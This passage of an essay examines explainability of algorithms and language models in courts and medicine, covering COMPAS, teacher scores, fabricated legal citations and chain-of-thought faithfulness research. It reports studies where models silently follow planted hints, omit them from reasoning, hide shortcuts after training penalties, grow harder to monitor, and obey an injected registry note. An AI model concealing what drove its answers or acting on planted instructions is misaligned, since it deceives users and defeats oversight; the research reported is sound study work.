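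The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minority offenders, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

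The court left the program closed and relied on the judge's own reasons. Wisconsin law already treated a sentence as legally flawed if the judge did not explain the reasoning behind it. Freeman argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court's approach failed to protect Loomis's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The warnings are of limited use because a judge who learns that a score may be biased still does not know how far to discount it. The requirement of independent reasons has a deeper problem. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. If scores never change a sentence, there is little point in showing them to judges, and if they sometimes do, some defendants are serving time partly on grounds they cannot test.

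### The Houston teachers' scores

A year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a score that mattered more to the outcome. From 2011 the district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher with a result below −2 was "well below" average. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but the two results fell into different categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of three years between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

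SAS kept its calculations secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores it received. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. The district admitted that no teacher could reproduce her score from this, and the teachers' expert could not either, even with far more access to the code. Errors were hard to correct. Each score depended on everyone else's, so changing one meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate individual scores.

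Under earlier decisions, a school had to tell a teacher why it was dismissing her in enough detail for her to "show any error that may exist". The Houston judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were gone. In 1982, an appeals court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough, because the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge held that teachers also needed a way to test their scores. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district could not then use the scores for decisions of this kind.

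The ruling let the teachers' claim go to trial but was not a final judgment in their favour. The judge rejected their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The remaining claim concerned whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, so a teacher could not use it to argue that the method was a poor measure of teaching.

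The case never reached trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported the settlement that October. According to the union's press release, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss any teacher over a score that the teacher could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

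The two rulings can be reconciled on their facts. Loomis could see the inputs to his score, and the judge gave other reasons for the sentence. In Houston, the score largely defined which teachers counted as ineffective. So it seems that the more a decision depends on a score, the more the affected person must be able to test it.

The Houston ruling also shows that a person can test a decision without understanding how it was made. A teacher with the data and the software could have proved an error by recalculating her score, even if she did not understand the statistics.

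A person can also contest a decision without knowing its grounds, by having someone else decide the whole case again, so the second premise is too strong as it stands. But a new hearing costs much more than correcting a known error, and a person who doesn't know why she lost can only guess which evidence to bring.

### Invented precedents

Loomis and the teachers had too little information, while language models gave courts pages of confident legal argument that cited nonexistent sources. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. After the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them, and in June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel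 fined them and their firm $5,000. Appeals courts have since repeated the line "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" which Hicks (2026) quotes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

The High Court of England and Wales dealt with two such cases together in June 2025, under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court or, in the worst cases, a crime. It also held that guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

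Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of these cases. It contained 212 in July 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

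New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, with more than five weeks of that quarter left. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and does not consider the total especially large. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, so the figures cannot show how many filings contain a false citation.

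In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that were not in the decisions he cited, and Wingate's order named people who had no part in the case. In October the judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern in one court and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. The lawyers could find these errors because the orders gave reasons and cited sources. If a judge had used a model to decide the case and announced only the result, the lawyers would have had no reasons or sources to check.

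### Real cases that do not support the argument

Companies that sell legal research tools tried to prevent invented cases with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a tool searches a database of real decisions and gives the results to a language model. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Stanford researchers led by Varun Magesh, tested how well this worked. The researchers wrote just over 200 legal questions and put them to Lexis+ AI, two tools from Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 without a legal database. The questions covered ordinary legal research, recent changes in the law, differences between courts, and simple facts about cases, and some contained a false assumption to test whether the tool would correct it.

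Lawyers then graded each answer, first on whether it was correct and then on whether the sources it cited supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source for something the source did not support. Under this definition, a tool can hallucinate while citing only real cases. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

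The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also cites. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and with proper support, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so for 42%. Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on only about 17%, but it refused to answer or gave no proper support on more than 60%. More than two in five of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations. The researchers chose many of the questions for their difficulty, so these are not error rates for everyday work. The products have also changed since the 2024 tests.

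Newer tests suggest that research tools have improved. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave about 200 research questions to lawyers, three legal AI products and ChatGPT. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Writing a whole brief is harder. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

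Hicks groups the possible mistakes by how they can be caught. The middle column below applies her list to the filing about the client in a coma.

| Mistake | In the filing | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The precedent does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| Misdescribed case | The precedent exists, but it stopped the clock for a child and not for an unconscious adult | Reading the decision |
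| Outdated case | A later court overruled the precedent | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision |
| Weak argument | The draft needlessly concedes that the client could have sued earlier | A lawyer who knows the client and the law |

Software can do the first check almost instantly. Free Law Project, the charity for which Hicks writes, matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million. Such software cannot tell whether a case supports the argument, so a lawyer who relies on it may fix the obvious problem and miss a serious one. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted, after opponents complained of fabricated quotations, that he had not verified the citations in a brief revised with AI. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

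### What lawyers have to verify

In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its existing ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they need not be experts. They must protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use the tools, and charge only for the time they spend. They must also check what they file with a court, including every citation.

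How much checking other work needs depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer has a model summarise a large number of contracts. If she has already compared its summaries with her own reading of a smaller sample, she may not have to read all the rest. The bar association accepts evidence from testing for such bulk work, but expects a lawyer to look at the sources herself before a court relies on them.

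U.S. courts differ on whether lawyers must disclose that they used AI. Some judges have required disclosure since 2023. An Illinois Supreme Court policy, in force since January 2025, permits AI in legal work and does not require disclosure in filings. In November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created a permanent committee to recommend safeguards for the courts' own use of AI. California required courts that let judges and staff use generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025, including steps to check the output for errors.

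A duty to verify is more useful than a duty to disclose, because a judge who learns that a lawyer used ChatGPT still does not know whether the citations are right. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 state court rule that requires filings to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The duty applies even when nobody can prove where an error came from. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal that relied on two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section and could not explain how the cases got there. The court struck them out and referred her for possible discipline without deciding whether she had used AI, since lawyers must check their authorities either way.

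None of these duties requires a lawyer to know how a model works internally. But American lawyers must also tell the court about any binding precedent they know of that goes against their client and that the other side has not mentioned. A lawyer who lets the model do all the searching may never learn of such a precedent.

### Machine output as evidence

Lawyers can check a legal argument in a library, but they may have nothing comparable to read when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence of what happened. American courts admit an expert's opinion under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence only if it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The opposing lawyer can also question the expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a gap in these rules. They cover an expert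 who relies on AI, but no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes closing the gap with hearsay law, which generally keeps out second-hand statements, partly because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker.

Federal rule-makers took a different approach. They had been studying AI evidence since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, and proposed a new Rule 707 in 2025. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. In draft notes, the rule-makers suggested that judges consider whether the inputs were adequate and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. Rule 707 would have required evidence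 that a system was reliable, but not necessarily an explanation of how it reached its conclusion.

Few people liked the proposal. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the aim but predicted that the text would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). Trial lawyers found the proposal too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May 2026 to revise the text and study it further, and the committee above it agreed in June.

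Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule would need more than three years to take effect. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule exists, trial judges have to adapt the general rules of evidence case by case.

### Asking a model what a word means

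Some judges have consulted language models about the law. American courts often give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning, and judges usually look for it in dictionaries or their own sense of the language. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, considered whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT and another model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Later that year he asked models about "physically restrained", in the case of a robber who had threatened someone with a gun. He reported both experiments in opinions separate from the court's, so the answers did not decide either case. He argued that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so may reflect how ordinary people use words.

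Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that argument on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories", and the dispute is over whether this includes a damaged GPS device. An earlier study had collected answers to these disputes from 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. Purushothama and colleagues put each dispute to 15 models in nine different forms. They asked whether the insurance covered the loss, giving the possible answers as "yes or no" and then as "no or yes". They also asked whether it did not cover the loss, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage, and which of two options was right, with the options in either order. None of these changes affects the meaning of "accessory", so a model with a stable understanding of the word should reach the same conclusion each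 time.

Small changes in the question often reversed the models' conclusions. Their answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and for some models only when the question was asked in certain forms. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party could choose the wording that gave the answer it wanted.

The experiment has two limits. The researchers tested GPT-4 and fourteen models with openly available weights, all well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be more consistent. They also measured the probability of a one-word answer, while Newsom asked open questions. But even consistent models would still leave a problem, because their definitions come without the kind of evidence a lawyer can challenge in a dictionary or survey. A dictionary gives examples of how people have used a word, and a survey counts how many people understand it in a certain way, so a lawyer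 can argue that the examples are old or the sample is biased. Newsom published his questions and the answers, which let the parties repeat the exercise with other wording. They could not do that if a judge consulted a model privately.

### Judges have hidden reasons too

One objection to demanding interpretable AI is that judges are no easier to interpret than machines. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in 1929 that he often decided by a hunch and looked for the legal reasons afterwards. The law firm Debevoise makes a similar point about human decisions in general, noting that a loan officer who rejects an applicant cannot say exactly how much each factor counted, or whether her view of the economy played a part. The firm argues that for most purposes AI needs to be only as explainable as the people it assists.

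Experiments support the objection. In a 2006 study, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to show either a low or a high number, before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled the high number gave sentences averaging about eight months, and those who rolled the low number gave about five. None of them would have listed the dice among their reasons, so by the standard this account applies to language models, their stated reasons would have been plausible but not faithful.

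The usual reply, which the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom developed in 1961, is that how a judge reaches a decision is separate from how she justifies it. An appeals court asks whether she applied the right law and whether the evidence supports her findings, and it can answer both questions from the published judgment without investigating her psychology. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer added in 1995 that a judge who gives a reason commits herself to it. If she writes that a time limit is paused for anyone who is unable to instruct a lawyer, her reason covers prisoners in isolation as well as patients in a coma. Lawyers will quote it to her in the next case, and she will have to follow it or explain why not.

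Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, but legal systems provide other safeguards. The judge tells the jurors what they must decide, the evidence is public, and an appeals court can overturn a conviction that no reasonable jury could have reached. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted verdicts without reasons but required that the accused be able to understand why the jury convicted him. It found a violation because the questions put to the jury were too vague to make this clear.

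The reply is also limited because the real cause of a decision matters in law when there is evidence that the cause was improper. If a judge took a bribe, her judgment cannot stand, however sound its published reasons are. Not knowing what went on in a judge's mind is acceptable in ordinary cases partly because the law has other protections, such as open hearings and rules that remove judges with a personal interest in the case.

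### Whether generated reasons can do the same work

Judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. If a judge reads a model's draft, checks the sources and agrees with the argument, the reasons become hers in the same way. She is committed to them in later cases and an appeals court can review them, so how the model produced the text matters little. The problem in New Jersey and Mississippi was that nobody had properly checked the reasons before they appeared under a judge's name.

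The position is different if the model in effect makes the decision. Take the elderly man whose council used a model to refuse him help at home. The reason given in his refusal letter was that he could manage most daily tasks, which an appeal panel can check against his file. If the medical notes contradict it, he wins without anyone needing to know how the model works. But the notes might support it even though the model actually refused him because his daughter lives nearby, a reason the rules do not allow. The panel would then find nothing wrong with the letter.

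A human official could hide an improper reason just as well, but she handles only some of the applications, while the model handles all of them. The same hidden factor could therefore affect every applicant who has a relative nearby. The model is also not committed to its reasons in Schauer's sense. It may refuse one applicant because he can cook and approve the next who can cook equally well, and it has no record of what it wrote unless the council shows it the earlier letter. The council could make that commitment itself by treating the stated grounds as its policy, comparing new decisions with old ones, and having an official correct those that conflict.

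The council has one advantage over an appeals court because it can rerun the case without the line about the daughter, whereas nobody can make a judge forget a fact and decide again. A right to contest a model's decision is therefore much more useful if the council must keep everything needed for a rerun and let someone acting for the applicant carry it out.

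## Whether a model's stated reasons and cited sources can be believed

A language model gives reasons whenever someone asks for them, but this does not by itself meet the demand for explanation. Unlike MYCIN, which displayed the rule it was using, a language model has no such rule to display. It produces its reasons the same way as its answer, one token at a time. In training, developers reward a model for predicting human writing, for giving answers that people rate highly and, increasingly, for reaching correct final answers. None of these rewards depends on whether the reasons report what produced the answer.

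A model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if they come before it. If the assistant writes "ceftriaxone" and then a justification, the justification cannot have caused the choice, although the same facts may have led to both. If the reasoning comes first, the model computes its answer partly from that text, so the reasoning may well influence the answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they answer. But the model can still draw on the whole prompt, so its answer can depend on something there that the reasoning never mentions.

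Even in simple arithmetic, a model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the column addition that children learn at school.

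### Planting a hint

To find out whether stated reasons leave out a cause, researchers need a case in which they already know one of the causes. They create such a case with a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked.
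3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They count how often the model's reasons in those cases mention the hint, usually with a second model as the judge.

For the woman with the kidney infection, the hint might be a line in the notes that the day team prefers gentamicin, another antibiotic. If the assistant switches to gentamicin but cites only her allergy and kidney function, its explanation omits the note that changed its answer.

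Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting such answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

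In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others were improper, such as an answer the model was apparently not supposed to have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader cannot take length as a sign of faithfulness. When the researchers rewarded models in training for answers that exploited a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

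### Newer models

Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The measured rate also depends on how the responses are classified. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

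Using a keyword count, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters more to a doctor than Young's other finding because many products show the user only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

Whether a model discloses a hint's influence also depends on where it finds the hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as emails suggesting liberal or conservative views. They put the same clue either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. Every model recorded this less often when the clue came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points.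 Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them, in some cases partly because they became less open about clues in the user's message. The test concerned opinions rather than medicine, but a hospital assistant that searches the record gets most of its information about a patient through tools.

Written reasoning may become a poorer guide as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, and that it could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

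Training can also stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean it took fewer, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, if a company penalised a clinical assistant for writing that it had copied an earlier doctor's diagnosis, the assistant might give better-looking reasons but copy just as often.

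### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered about nine in ten correctly. The researchers then added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others did. This deference is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. The danger is that a doctor reading most of these explanations would see only medical reasoning.

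In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the models support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question, then hid the quoted passages one at a time. The answer changed for only about one step in ten. They take this as a sign that most of the steps had not determined the answer. This result is weaker evidence than the hint test's, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who honestly listed all of them might also keep her diagnosis if one were removed.

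In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a much larger test, with 8,627 questions. They were concerned with errors that reach a model through the medical record, such as a mistaken diagnosis that doctors copy from note to note until it looks like established history. They added to the questions either a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. Attributing an assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 when the assertion was attributed to the patient.

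For a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence at all, whether or not they had followed it:

| Text that the researchers examined | Did not mention the false claim | Did not mention the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's final response | 52% | 87% |
| Final responses of two open-weight models | 10% and 54% | 73% and 93% |

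The chains of thought of the two open-weight models left out the misleading sentence far less often, in only 2% to 19% of cases. Outsiders cannot see GPT-5.4's full chain of thought. The bare assertion misled the models most often and was also the harder of the two to notice in a response.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also used another model to look for decisions steered by something other than the clinical evidence. When set to raise a false alarm on 5% of sound decisions, it caught 46% of the steered decisions from the best chain of thought, but at most 18% from any final response. With a description of the typical warning signs, those figures rose to 78% and 32%. They wrote the description from the same data, so the higher figures are probably optimistic. Still, a hospital that cannot see the chain of thought loses much of its chance of catching such errors.

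### Tests on legal questions

In law, the counterpart is to change the authority that the model cites as the basis for its answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, did this with seven open-weight models. They told the models to name the governing authority, and the models did so correctly in 67% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task.

Sadhu and colleagues asked models about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, keeping the facts the same but changing the article of the Convention they asked about. In one pair of questions, the models had to decide whether the facts violated Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases. That range is hard to interpret alone, because the same facts can breach both articles or neither. Sadhu and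 colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the two correct answers differ, so a model applying the named authority correctly would always change its verdict. In 12 such cases about confidentiality agreements, the models changed their verdict only 50% to 67% of the time. An unchanged verdict in these cases shows that at least one answer was wrong, but the model may have misread the clause rather than ignored it.

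They also gave the models excerpts from American judgments and asked them to choose the holding (the legal rule a case stands for) from five options. When they replaced the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice in at most 22% of cases. A lawyer might also keep the same answer, because the rest of the excerpt still described the dispute. But the result shows that a model can cite a precedent by name and reach the same conclusion when that name is removed. Each test used about 30 cases per model, and the models were much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

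An experiment by Sadhu and colleagues is relevant to documents that come from an opponent. They hid a fake registry note in the facts, with an instruction to find a violation. Five models found a violation in 73% to 96% of cases. They would often have found one anyway, and the note changed the verdict in 19% to 41% of cases.

### What a missing mention proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. A junior doctor who hears that a consultant favours gentamicin may look at the chart again, find good reasons for the drug and write down only those. Her note leaves out the consultant's preference, but the reasons she gives may still have persuaded her.

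Linzmayer and Elhadad ran an experiment that can help distinguish these possibilities. They took 40 chains of thought in which a small open-weight model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each one at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish. If it still reached the wrong answer, the reasoning before the cut must have carried the misleading sentence's influence.

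After a false clinical claim, roughly the first third of the reasoning was typically enough to produce the wrong answer half the time. In those cases the written reasoning helped cause the answer, although it did not reveal where the idea had come from. After a bare assertion, reaching that rate typically took almost three-quarters of the text, so most of the reasoning had done little to bring about the conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad caution that they did not compare these cases with ordinary reasoning, in which the answer may also emerge late.

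Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its chain of thought to solve a hard problem. But if a model does better when it writes out its steps, that doesn't prove the content of those steps mattered, because some models also do better when they can write meaningless filler such as rows of dots. They recommend that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation test it and report the results.

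Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other models as predictors and found that explanations helped on average, though not for every model and subject. About 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from small ones, led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. Stated reasons are therefore some evidence of how a model behaves, but they are not reliable enough for a doctor or an appeal panel to treat a particular explanation as the cause of a particular answer.

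### Whether the cited sources support the text

Cited sources are easier to assess because a reader can open a guideline and look for the statement without knowing anything about the model. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford automated this check with a program called SourceCheckup, which splits a medical answer into separate statements and compares each one with the sources the model gave. In 2025 they published results for seven language models on 800 medical questions.

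Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Doctors who checked a sample largely agreed with the program. An unsupported statement may still be true. If the model only cited the wrong page, the error wastes the doctor's time but does not mislead her about the treatment.

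A model without access to a search tool may also invent the source. Later in 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and looked up all 176 citations. About 20% did not exist, and 45% of the real ones contained errors such as a wrong date or identifier. The model invented 6% of its citations on major depression but 28% and 29% on two less studied disorders, so a user who tests such a tool on a familiar subject may come to trust it too much. Both studies tested older models, and current products may do better. Legal research tools have also cited real cases for claims those cases do not support.

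As with Watson for Oncology, a citation that passes every check still does not show that the source led to the advice. Some systems separate the two by design. Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe a prototype in which a conventional classifier predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model that can search a medical reference work makes its own prediction and writes an explanation. The program shows this explanation only if the two predictions match, which they did for 82% of patients. A doctor would then read a sourced account of why such a patient may have diabetes, but it comes from a system that did not make the classifier's prediction. (Another part of the prototype does estimate which measurements influenced the classifier.)

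### Justifying an answer and explaining its cause

Wasserstrom's distinction between how a judge reaches a decision and how she justifies it also settles much of the dispute over the reasons a model generates. A justification gives grounds for accepting an answer, which a reader can check wherever they came from, while a causal explanation describes what made the model produce the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medical reasoning. The explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer but can still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

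That help comes from checking the reasons. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, so the odds that its advice is correct are 9 to 1. If it writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong advice, reading them doesn't change the odds. Now suppose the doctor compares each reason with the chart, and the reasons match it for 95% of right answers but only a third of wrong ones. When they match, the odds rise to 9 × 0.95 ÷ 0.33, or about 26 to 1, and the chance that the advice is right rises to about 96%.

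Checking takes expertise as well as time. Afolabi and colleagues showed the three models' answers to patients' questions to five physicians and ten laypeople. The physicians found clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated the models about equally.

Whether a justification is enough depends on what the reader has to decide:

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The doctor decides whether ceftriaxone is acceptable for this patient | A justification she can check against the chart and the guideline |
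| The doctor adjusts the assistant's estimate for a recent hospital stay | The cause, because she must know whether the estimate already includes the stay |
| The hospital decides whether to trust the assistant with other allergic patients | The cause, or test results for many such patients |
| The court weighs the argument in the coma patient's filing | A justification, with precedents the judge can read |
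| The lawyer decides whether the draft left out a contrary precedent | Her own search, because neither the draft's reasons nor their cause would supply the missing case |
| The man refused help at home wants to know whether his daughter's address counted against him | The cause |

Even in the first row, a justification supports only the specific claim it addresses. The doctor can establish that ceftriaxone is acceptable by confirming that the rash was mild and that the guideline permits the drug. She still doesn't know whether it is the best choice, because the assistant may not have mentioned a better one.

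Knowing the cause of a model's answer matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends ceftriaxone for a patient whose severe reaction to penicillin is recorded only in a scanned letter. When the developer asks why, the model writes that it judged the reaction to be mild. The developer might then train it on more examples of severe reactions. But if the real cause was that the hospital's software never passed scanned letters to the model, this training would not help the next patient whose allergy is recorded only in one.

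## Finding the cause of an error

MYCIN's first explanation command was a debugging aid, and finding faults is still one of the most practical reasons for wanting to know why a system gave an output. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems make errors, and many of those errors recur.
2. To repair an error or prevent similar ones, somebody has to know its cause.
3. The output alone often does not show the cause.
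4. The people responsible for a system therefore need another way to find out what produced its output.

A good log might satisfy the conclusion, which does not specifically require an explanation of the internal mechanism. Two cases from before generative AI support the third premise. In both, a high accuracy score made the fault harder to notice.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

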